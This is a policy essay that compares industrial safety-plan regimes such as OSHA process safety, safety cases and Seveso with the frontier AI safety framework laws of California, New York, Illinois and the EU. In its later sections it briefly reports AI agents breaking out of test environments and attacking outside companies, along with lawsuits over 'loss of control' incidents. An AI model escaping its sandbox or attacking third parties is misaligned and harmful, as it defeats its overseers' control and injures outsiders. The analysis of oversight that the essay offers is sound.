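# Industrial safety plans and frontier AI safety frameworks: where the comparison fails and which lessons still apply

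## Safety plans that firms write for themselves, in industry and at AI companies

A self-written safety plan is a document in which a firm identifies the hazards of its own activity, chooses controls for them and commits itself, under a legal duty, to follow those controls. The rules for chemical plants, offshore platforms, food factories, shipping lines and airlines all require something of this kind. Such rules are called management-based regulation, in which the state requires firms to plan and manage risk but lets them choose the controls.

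The European Union has applied a version of this approach to frontier developers since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The plan that a frontier developer publishes is called its frontier safety framework, or "frontier AI framework" in the American statutes. People disagree about how much the older industries' experience helps here.

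### A chemical plant and its plan

A factory that makes bleach by feeding chlorine gas into caustic soda may receive the chlorine by rail tank car, and a large leak can kill people downwind. In the United States, such a factory is covered by the process safety management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency) issued in 1992. The standard applies once the factory holds 1,500 pounds of chlorine, a small fraction of one rail car. This weight is a hazard proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for danger and triggers duties.

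The firm first gathers facts about the hazards of the substance and the equipment, such as how toxic the gas is, how much is on site, and which pressures and temperatures are safe. A team then works out what could go wrong. At least one member must have experience of that particular process. Many teams use a hazard and operability study, in which they go through the drawings pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow, or flow in the wrong direction. If the caustic soda stops flowing, for example, chlorine keeps entering the tank with nothing left to react with, and gas escapes. The team lists the hose between the rail car and the factory separately, because if it bursts, the car empties into the air.

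Next the team chooses controls for each entry. For the caustic soda, that might be a probe that shuts the chlorine valve when the solution is nearly spent, and a scrubber on the vent to catch any gas that still escapes. For the hose, it might be valves at both ends that close when a gas detector trips. OSHA's standard requires the firm to find the hazards, deal with the team's recommendations and record what it did about them, but it does not name any of these devices.

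The rest of the plan turns those choices into routine. Engineers write operating procedures, including what an operator does when a reading leaves the safe range. The firm trains operators to follow them, and maintenance crews test valves and alarms on a schedule. A duty called management of change requires the firm to assess the safety of each modification before making it, so a purchasing manager who finds a cheaper hose in a different alloy cannot order it without that assessment. The firm periodically audits itself to check whether people follow the procedures. It investigates accidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The team uses the findings to update the hazard analysis, which it also reviews in full every few years.

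A plant in Festus, Missouri, that repackaged chlorine from rail cars had emergency valves of this kind in 2002, when a hose burst and some 48,000 pounds of chlorine escaped. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates such accidents, traced the burst to the wrong metal in the hose's braid. Corrosion had stopped most of the emergency valves from closing, so the leak went on for hours. The plant had chosen sensible controls, but its own checks had not revealed that the hose was wrong and that most of the valves no longer worked.

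### Why legislators leave the plan to the firm

A legislator could instead write fixed technical rules, such as a required pipe thickness or valve type. Such rules are clear and easy to inspect, and they work well where sites are alike and the technology changes little. Chemical plants differ from one another, and their technology keeps changing. A valve rule that suits the bleach factory would not suit a refinery, and the factory's engineers know their own process far better than an inspector does. A legislator could also regulate results, for example by capping how much chlorine a site may release in a year. But a catastrophic release may happen once in a plant's life or never, so a site's clean record is little evidence that it is safe. The remaining option is to regulate how firms plan for safety.

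Letting a firm write its own safety plan is appealing when the firm knows more than the regulator, but the regulator will then struggle to tell a good plan from one that is merely plausible. The firm also pays for the controls and bears only part of the harm when they fail, so it has some reason to identify the hazards that are cheap to fix and to be optimistic about the others. Or it may write a good plan for the inspector and run the plant differently.

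Industrial regimes differ a good deal in what they do about this, chiefly in who besides the firm looks at the plan:

- Nuclear licensing is the strictest: a company must satisfy a state regulator with its safety analysis to obtain an operating licence, the official permission that it must hold before it runs a reactor.
- The UK offshore regime, which followed the fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, requires for each oil and gas installation a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), which the regulator has to accept.
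- The EU's Seveso Directive, which takes its name from an Italian town that a dioxin release contaminated in 1976, obliges sites with more than a listed tonnage of dangerous substances to write an accident prevention policy, and those with the largest tonnages to send the authorities a full safety report.
- US process safety management, the bleach factory's regime, has no such submission; the plan stays on site until an inspector asks for it.
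- Food hazard plans require a manufacturer to find the steps at which contamination could get in or survive, set limits there (a minimum cooking temperature, for instance) and keep records that inspectors can read.
- The shipping safety management code, which the International Maritime Organization adopted after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, requires a shipping company to run a documented safety system, and the ship's flag state, or a private body acting for it, certifies that system.
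- Aviation safety management obliges airlines and other aviation organisations to collect reports of hazards continually, assess the risks and track whether their fixes work.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

Frontier developers wrote their first frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, the state's legislators found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The statute made the practice a legal requirement. The companies' frameworks vary in layout, but most have the same components, and the threat of biological weapons is a convenient example for explaining them.

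The framework opens with risk domains, the kinds of severe harm that the company commits to watch for. Nearly all frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons and hacking, and many add AI that automates AI research or escapes human control. The state laws set an outer limit by defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form.

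For each domain the company then sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, had two for biology. A model reached "High" if it could give meaningful help to a novice (someone with basic technical training) in making a known biological threat. It reached "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OSHA's threshold of 1,500 pounds of chlorine triggers requirements for the bleach factory in a similar way, but OpenAI set its thresholds itself.

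Evaluations measure where a model stands relative to a threshold. In biology, a company may ask the model questions about failed laboratory procedures, have specialists try to extract dangerous instructions from it, or compare how far novices get on a task with and without its help. For hacking, the company can have the model attack practice targets in an isolated network.

If the results show that a model has reached a threshold, or the company cannot rule this out, it adds safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, such as training it to refuse, filtering out dangerous answers, and checking more closely who has an account. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. If the concern is what the model itself might do, the company may monitor its actions or limit what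 it can access.

The rest of a framework covers governance, including who inside the company decides whether to release a model, who can object, which outsiders see the evidence, and how the framework itself changes. Most parts of a framework have a counterpart at the bleach factory. The domains and evaluations correspond to the hazard analysis, and the safeguards to the valves and scrubbers. The published frameworks concentrate on the decision to release, and cover staff training, maintenance and management of change in less detail than an industrial plan does.

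### What the laws require, and of whom

The three state laws are similar. Each applies to a company once it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The full duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with such a model but less revenue does not have to write a framework. It must still publish a short transparency report with each new model (covering details such as release date, languages and intended uses), report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The revenue threshold is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. California's legislators explained in the law's findings that they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier,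 but conceded that such companies may pose catastrophic risks later.

A large developer has to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on ten topics, and the list is almost word for word the same in all three states:

1. use of national, international and industry standards;
2. thresholds for dangerous capability;
3. mitigations;
4. review of those mitigations before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
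5. outside assessment;
6. updates to the framework;
7. security of unreleased weights;
8. response to incidents;
9. internal governance;
10. risks from internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

The developer describes its own approach on each point. No state sets a capability threshold, names a test or fixes a minimum safeguard. New York comes closest to requiring more, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

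The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American one, and has no revenue test. General-purpose models above the threshold are presumed to carry systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The requirement to write a framework comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show compliance, and the Act itself does not mention one. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter write a framework covering at least four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The European regulator therefore reads the full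 documents, while the public may get a summary. An American developer publishes its framework but may redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; framework duty only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; transparency report with each new model; regular summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services; incident reports; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
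| New York RAISE Act | Same triggers, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state; exempts universities' academic research | As California, without a whistleblower section; disclosure statement to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same triggers | As California; disclosure statement to the state emergency management agency; annual independent audit | Act in force 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
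| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue trigger | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model; Code signatories also write a framework and model reports | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

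The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only its framework and audit requirements start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's legal summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), gives the same dates, but the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date of the whole law from 2027 to 2028. The duty to publish transparency reports has no date of its own, so it seems to start in 2027, yet a large developer's report must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later. This should matter little in practice, because California has required a framework since January 2026 from any company large enough to be covered.

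Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports any material departures from the statute. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor has to certify only that the developer has substantially complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework, so a developer that faithfully observes lax thresholds could pass.

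New York has taken a different approach to outside review of frameworks. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. Unlike California's law, the amended Act still gives a new office broad power to write rules, including a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review them. California's statute does not make any agency responsible for judging the quality of a framework.

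In *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey compares the three state laws and defends their common design. He argues that lawmakers should begin by mandating transparency, because detailed technical rules would fall behind the technology. The bleach factory argument is similar, but it is based on the variety between sites rather than the speed of change.

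Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, but Congress could still override them. By late November 2026, federal attempts to override state AI laws had produced an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state laws contain. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November that state laws more protective than the bill should survive.

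### Eight differences

The bleach factory and the AI developer each write a safety plan and are responsible for following it. But they differ in at least eight ways that could determine whether the plan improves safety.

1. An inspector can weigh chlorine. Nobody has an agreed unit for how dangerous a model is before it does harm.
2. Chemical safety rules rest on a long and grim record of accidents, and frontier AI has a short one.
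3. A reactor or an offshore platform needs official permission to operate. None of the four AI laws makes a developer wait for approval before it releases a model.
4. A chemical process may run for years with small modifications, while developers replace or alter their models within months.
5. Thousands of firms handle chlorine, and its toxicology is public knowledge. A handful of companies build frontier models, and they also produce much of the science on what those models can do.
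6. A chlorine leak disperses. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, stays in circulation, and its developer cannot recall it.
7. The worst chemical accident harms a region, and insurers can put a price on much of it. The harms that the AI laws have in view could cross borders and exceed what any insurer would cover.
8. A factory stays where its owner built it, under the law of that place. A developer can move training, staff or releases to another jurisdiction far more easily.

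## The view that industrial plan regimes can be adapted to AI

People who would carry the industrial approach over to AI accept that a model is not much like a tank of chlorine. They think the differences make self-written plans more necessary. If the technology is too new and changeable for a legislator to know the right controls, companies have to choose them, and the government's job is to make them choose carefully and to check that they did. Supporters of this view include scholars of regulation, AI policy researchers, and the academics who advised California before it passed its law.

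### Too varied for fixed rules

Coglianese and Crum (2025), a law professor and a computer scientist, make the general case in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed rules suit AI poorly. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail on a road, because someone has to know in advance where the road runs. The rule-maker needs a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for reasons people understand. But people use the same AI model for research, coding and drafting, small choices in data and training can change how a model behaves, and developers keep altering their models. Coglianese and Crum give a ban on racial variables in decision-making software as an example of a rule that misfires. A model can still infer race from zip codes, and a blunt ban could keep the developer from finding that out.

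This variety is the reason for preferring management-based regulation, as it is with chemical plants. Coglianese and Crum would require a firm to document what its system is for, list the ways it could fail, test it, fix the problems the tests reveal and repeat the process. Regulators or outside auditors could read the records. They apply this to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not identify what she was. They suggest that a regulator or auditor who had reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more night-time testing.

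They would keep fixed rules for narrow problems. Regulators can test an AI-assisted car brake the same way as any other brake, and they could require a chatbot to give out a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. They would also tighten the "leash" where the danger is greater or a system has a bad record, if necessary by requiring the firm to get the regulator's approval for its plan.

Their argument covers every kind of AI, from film recommendations to hiring software, and is strongest when applied to that whole range. Frontier developers are few and train their models in broadly similar ways, so for them the argument rests more on the many uses of each model and on the speed of change. The engineers at a bleach factory know more than the inspector, and they know enough to choose controls well because they can say what happens when the caustic soda runs out. An AI developer also knows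 more than its regulator, which is a good reason to let it choose the controls, but the argument doesn't show that it knows enough to choose them well.

### Safety cases for AI models

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that developers write a safety case for each major decision, such as a release. A safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas a frontier safety framework is a company-wide policy. The developer has to argue that the model is safe enough for that use, and the reviewer presumes that it is not until the argument convinces them.

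Their sketch of such a case has four parts. The objective is a level of risk, for example a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, such as that the model is too weak to cause that much harm even if someone tries to use it that way. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much users will improve the model after release. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, for instance that people can reach the model only through the company's own service. If later improvements exceed the forecast, the developer needs a new case.

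Under this proposal, a company that has fully followed its framework must still explain why a model below its capability thresholds is safe. Unlike an Illinois audit, a safety case would therefore open the thresholds themselves to scrutiny, provided someone competent reads it.

Buhl and colleagues also say safety cases are better than fixed rules when rules are hard to write and slow to change, when developers know much more than regulators, when the risk is high, and when there are few firms and they can bear the cost. They think most of these conditions hold for frontier AI, but they call high risk only "possible" because experts disagree about it.

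### What the safety engineers say is missing

Safety engineers have been more critical. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers adopted the name and basic idea of the safety case but left out much of its method.

They first object to when AI safety cases begin. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and test whether it does anything dangerous. Nobody would accept that for an aircraft engine, whose safety depends on decisions made throughout its design, with testing as only one step. For a model, the equivalent decisions include what to remove from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can no longer follow.

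Hazard analysis for AI is also thin. Engineers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepted the remaining risk. AI researchers tend to start from a few catastrophic scenarios. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a well-known hazard, such as a model that has learned the wrong goal, counts only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

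Sometimes no argument connects a safety claim to its evidence, as in one published template's claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. AI also lacks the standards that engineers in other industries use to derive their safety requirements. Carmakers, for example, have an international standard that sets safety levels for their systems.

AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if the methods do not transfer. The same objection applies to everyone who cites an industrial regime as a precedent for AI, because the regime's record results from all of its parts together, including those the borrower leaves out.

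The criticism fits some of the AI work better than the rest. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document that a developer should begin during design, although they say little about how. The engineers are also open to the project, and sketch how a developer might handle knowledge of weapons that a model picks up from its training data. The developer cannot filter all of it out, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and because that training is imperfect, it adds a second safeguard. Someone with the authority to decide then either accepts the remaining risk or requires more protection.

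The sketch does not explain how to measure the remaining risk. To decide when to stop, it uses a British principle under which a firm must reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. It offers this principle even for a model that might, with some tiny probability, cause an existential catastrophe, an effectively infinite harm. It is hard to see how the principle helps there, since no cost is excessive compared with an infinite harm.

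Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case only confirms what the firm has already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related complaint that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The engineers answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence throughout development, so his complaint applies to the version of safety cases that AI researchers have built.

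### Broad duties first, specific rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the safety case proposal, sets out a plan for how regulation should develop. It contrasts a principle, such as a duty to keep AI systems "safe and secure", with a rule, such as a duty to run a specified test. Rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt more easily, but someone has to judge whether a company has met them.

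While the science is young, they would start with principles. Legislators would require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level and let them choose how. Regulators would watch closely, with powers to demand information and correct bad practice, and might station staff permanently in developers' offices. Independent third parties would test models and check whether companies follow their own policies. Governments would meanwhile hire and train people who can judge the results. As good practice becomes clear, regulators would turn it into rules. A few rules could come immediately, such as one listing the facts developers must report about each model.

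The paper lists seven assumptions behind this sequence and accepts that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. The most important is probably that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. Another is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which the paper acknowledges counts against both broad duties and detailed rules. A company that skimps on safety will abuse the first, but it will also look for gaps in the second.

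Industrial history does not settle whether regulation should start with rules or principles. According to Schuett and colleagues, nuclear regulation in the United States began with concrete rules and later moved towards principles. But in-house experts wrote those early rules, and Schuett and colleagues think AI regulators do not yet have enough of that expertise.

The American state laws do not fully carry out even the first step. Schuett and colleagues want developers to have a duty to keep risk acceptable, but a developer can comply with the state laws by describing its approach and following it, even if that approach accepts a great deal of risk. The EU AI Act comes closer because it imposes a duty to reduce systemic risk.

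### Plans as a source of evidence

California's law grew out of a related idea. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written in response, endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The state would rely on developers' expertise and require them to publish what they do. It would then check their claims through independent assessment, protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. The report cites the consumer products and energy industries as examples of the value of combining companies' expertise with independent checks of their safety claims.

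They also recommend policies that generate evidence. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the approach into practice. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also one of the California Report's two lead writers. The guide starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. Mandatory plans and disclosures are meant to ease the dilemma by producing the evidence that later laws will need. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already described the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", and the Brookings explainer *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy in similar terms.

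A frontier safety framework is also supposed to help legislators learn what the dangers are, a purpose that industrial safety plans hardly have. The bleach factory's plan, for example, applies known toxicology to one site. On this view, even a mediocre framework is useful because legislators can learn from it. But they learn only what companies choose to measure and publish, and the results are hard to compare because each developer picks its own tests and thresholds. The Carnegie paper lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

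Verification is so far the weaker half of the design. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the California law gives the state no systematic way to do so, and enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI was arguing against making the law a national standard, but the statute supports its claim on this point. Illinois requires an audit, which is closer to what the California Report recommended.

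### Whether planning rules work

The best evidence that planning duties change what firms do comes from pollution regulation. By the early 1990s, several American states had begun to require factories that used toxic chemicals to study their processes and write plans for reducing pollution. The laws did not dictate equipment or set a limit for each plant. In a 2007 evaluation, the environmental economist Lori Bennear tracked about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared plants in the 14 states that had planning laws with plants elsewhere, using the quantities of toxic chemicals that plants reported to a federal inventory. Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by about 30 per cent more than she would have expected without the laws. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

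That is a large effect for a rule that only requires planning. There are at least two plausible explanations for why it faded. The plants may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them, or the planning may have turned into paperwork. Planning that turned into paperwork would be more worrying for AI, because a framework has to keep working as models become more dangerous.

The study also dealt with a different kind of problem from the one the AI laws address. Plants release toxic chemicals every year, so Bennear could measure the pounds released, although she relied on the plants' own figures. The AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes that may never happen, so a similar study would have no outcomes to count. Bennear also had thousands of plants in other states for comparison, whereas almost every large frontier developer will fall under the same few laws, leaving no comparison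 group.

Coglianese and Crum cite her study, along with research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after regulators required food producers to have hazard plans. These illnesses are also frequent enough to count. Safety cases deal with rare disasters, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little empirical evidence" of their effectiveness. Practitioners mostly believe that safety cases work, but this is weak support because they are judging their own method. Ibrahim Habli, one of the York engineers, is lead author on one of the papers that Buhl and colleagues cite on the lack of evidence.

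*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds those on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. Researchers in this group recommend a single oversight body with technical expertise, monitoring from development onwards, private auditors under public supervision, and compulsory reporting of accidents and near misses. They also recognise that AI systems are opaque and that safety goals are less clear for AI than for a power station. By contrast, researchers who consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly stress how badly the model fits.

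This optimism is weak evidence that the regimes can be adapted. Hatz included only works that make recommendations for AI, so the review would leave out a scholar who had looked at reactor safety and found nothing to recommend. The works also make proposals that had not been tried on an AI developer at the time of writing.

### What the view concedes

Supporters of this view think a duty to plan is not enough. Coglianese and Crum warn that, without continuing oversight, firms will "go through the motions" of planning. They conclude that regulators or third parties must audit firms and be able to see how a model was trained and how it operates.

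Someone also has to be able to judge what the audits find. Schuett and colleagues call for governments to build this capacity "urgently", but people who have it are in demand elsewhere. Of those who worked on or advised the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works at the California office that receives developers' summaries of internal risk.

The most serious concession concerns models capable of great harm. Almost every AI safety case so far argues that the model is too weak to do such harm. Buhl and colleagues expected that argument to fail as models improved, and it is already harder to make about hacking. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues had reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A developer whose model is capable of serious harm has to argue instead that its safeguards will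 hold, or that the model will reliably not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet has well-established methods for supporting either claim, and that even developers do not understand how their systems work inside.

They answer that a developer should not deploy a sufficiently dangerous model until the developer can make an adequate case. That requires someone with the power to refuse deployment. In the industries the method comes from, a regulator often has that power, but none of the four AI laws makes release depend on a regulator's approval.

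## The view that AI needs state-set standards and stronger powers

The bleach factory chooses its own controls, but it isn't the only judge of whether they are good enough. OSHA's standard requires the firm to document that its equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". These include published codes for pressure vessels and pipes, and a trade association's guidance on chlorine hoses. If a firm's plan allowed the wrong alloy in a hose, the firm could follow the plan exactly and still break the rule. Inspectors can check the hose against the guidance and get dangerous work stopped. British inspectors can order the work stopped on the spot, while OSHA's have to ask a federal court.

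People who want the state to set standards for AI argue that firms' own plans work in industry because accepted codes and capable inspectors back them up, and that AI has very little of either. No accepted code says how reliably a model must refuse to help someone make a pathogen, or how much testing should come before a release. Few officials could inspect a developer's work. The main thing a state can enforce is therefore the framework, which the developer wrote itself. If OpenAI had set its "High" threshold for biology so far up that no model would reach it for years, California could penalise the company for ignoring the threshold but not for choosing it.

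Such a law may even favor developers that promise less. A developer that commits to ten tests and runs nine has broken California's law, while one that commits to five and runs them all has complied.

California's legislators knowingly left standards and independent audits out of the bill. Staff of a California Assembly committee wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

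### Does any law require adequate practices?

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the summer of 2026, makes the strongest form of this argument. It says that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier AI, and that the three leading developers have all walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years.

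The claim about the law is right for the three American statutes, none of which sets a minimum safeguard. New York's new office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to add one.

The claim is too strong if it is meant to cover Europe. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risk and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for those models. Providers must do both well enough, whatever they have promised. But the Code of Practice lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Commission will have to work out case by case what the Act requires.

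American courts can also ask whether a company took reasonable care, usually after someone has been hurt. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case may show how far general law applies to AI, but a judgment on past attacks is much less useful to developers than a standard they can read beforehand.

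### Borrowed words and missing thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr argued that engineers should estimate the size of a risk and that society should decide, through its political institutions, how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

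Once there is a limit, engineers can work out what each component has to achieve. Many industries use safety integrity levels for this. At the lowest level, an emergency shut-off system may fail up to one in every ten times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than one in every 10,000. The safety case then sets out the argument that the system meets its assigned level.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of using the vocabulary of safety engineering without following this order. Google DeepMind's framework referred to a robustness target "set based on a safety case", although in engineering the target comes first and the case shows that the system meets it. In their documents, other developers promise to show that a model will not "undermine" safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they define neither term and give no probability for either. "Red-teaming" has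 also changed meaning. In computer security it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds, while AI companies use the word for probing a model until it produces something harmful. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that officials may hear familiar words and approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

The paper is mainly about military AI, where officials approve systems against engineering standards and mixing up terms could get someone killed. Under the state AI laws, nobody approves systems, so mixing up terms matters less. The paper is still right that a capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how much risk the public has agreed to bear.

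The argument has two weaknesses. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss loss of control and similar dangers as speculative, but they wrote in April 2025, before AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked real companies. ARI and California want state standards largely because of those dangers. The nuclear precedent is also messier than their paper suggests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986, nearly three decades after the country's first full-scale nuclear power station started up. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on a threshold can take "years or decades". In the meantime, nuclear regulators relied on engineering rules, which AI regulators also lack.

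### A federal minimum

ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have developers keep writing their own frameworks but have a federal regulator decide what counts as adequate. It would use the same computing threshold as the state laws but replace their revenue test with a minimum of $100 million spent on training in the past year. A start-up with no revenue would therefore need a framework if it met both thresholds.

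Each framework would have to cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction (including explosives), hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and models that act against their developers' wishes. After the first round of frameworks, the regulator would set minimum standards, drawing on developers' commitments, government testing, independent research and examiners' findings. It would revise them periodically. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of the others.

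ARI distinguishes between two kinds of check that the Illinois audit does not separate. Compliance assurance checks whether the developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance checks whether the framework is good enough. Under ARI's proposal, government teams would do both at first. Some would test models, and others would supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance work, but ARI says that no healthy market of them exists yet. The government would always judge adequacy itself. It could also halt a dangerous activity in an emergency, subject to rapid court review.

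Under the blueprint, the safety margin that the standards guarantee can only rise. ARI wants this because companies have loosened their own commitments. But some early standards will be mistaken, and a regulator may want to drop a test that turns out to measure nothing useful. The blueprint lets the regulator relax a technical requirement as long as the public is no less safe. To show that, the regulator would have to measure safety, which nobody can yet do well for these models.

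### California's November 2026 recommendations

California may go further. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked outside companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the ideas came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The California Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and published its report in November.

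The main proposal in the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards. Independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Under current law, developers only have to describe their own reviews. The announcement applies the standards to "all AI companies", but the Anadolu Agency account in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* limits them to major developers of advanced models.

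The testers would be independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that check developers' safety claims and practices. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise, and might assign verifiers to developers instead of letting developers hire them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works for the testing nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues.

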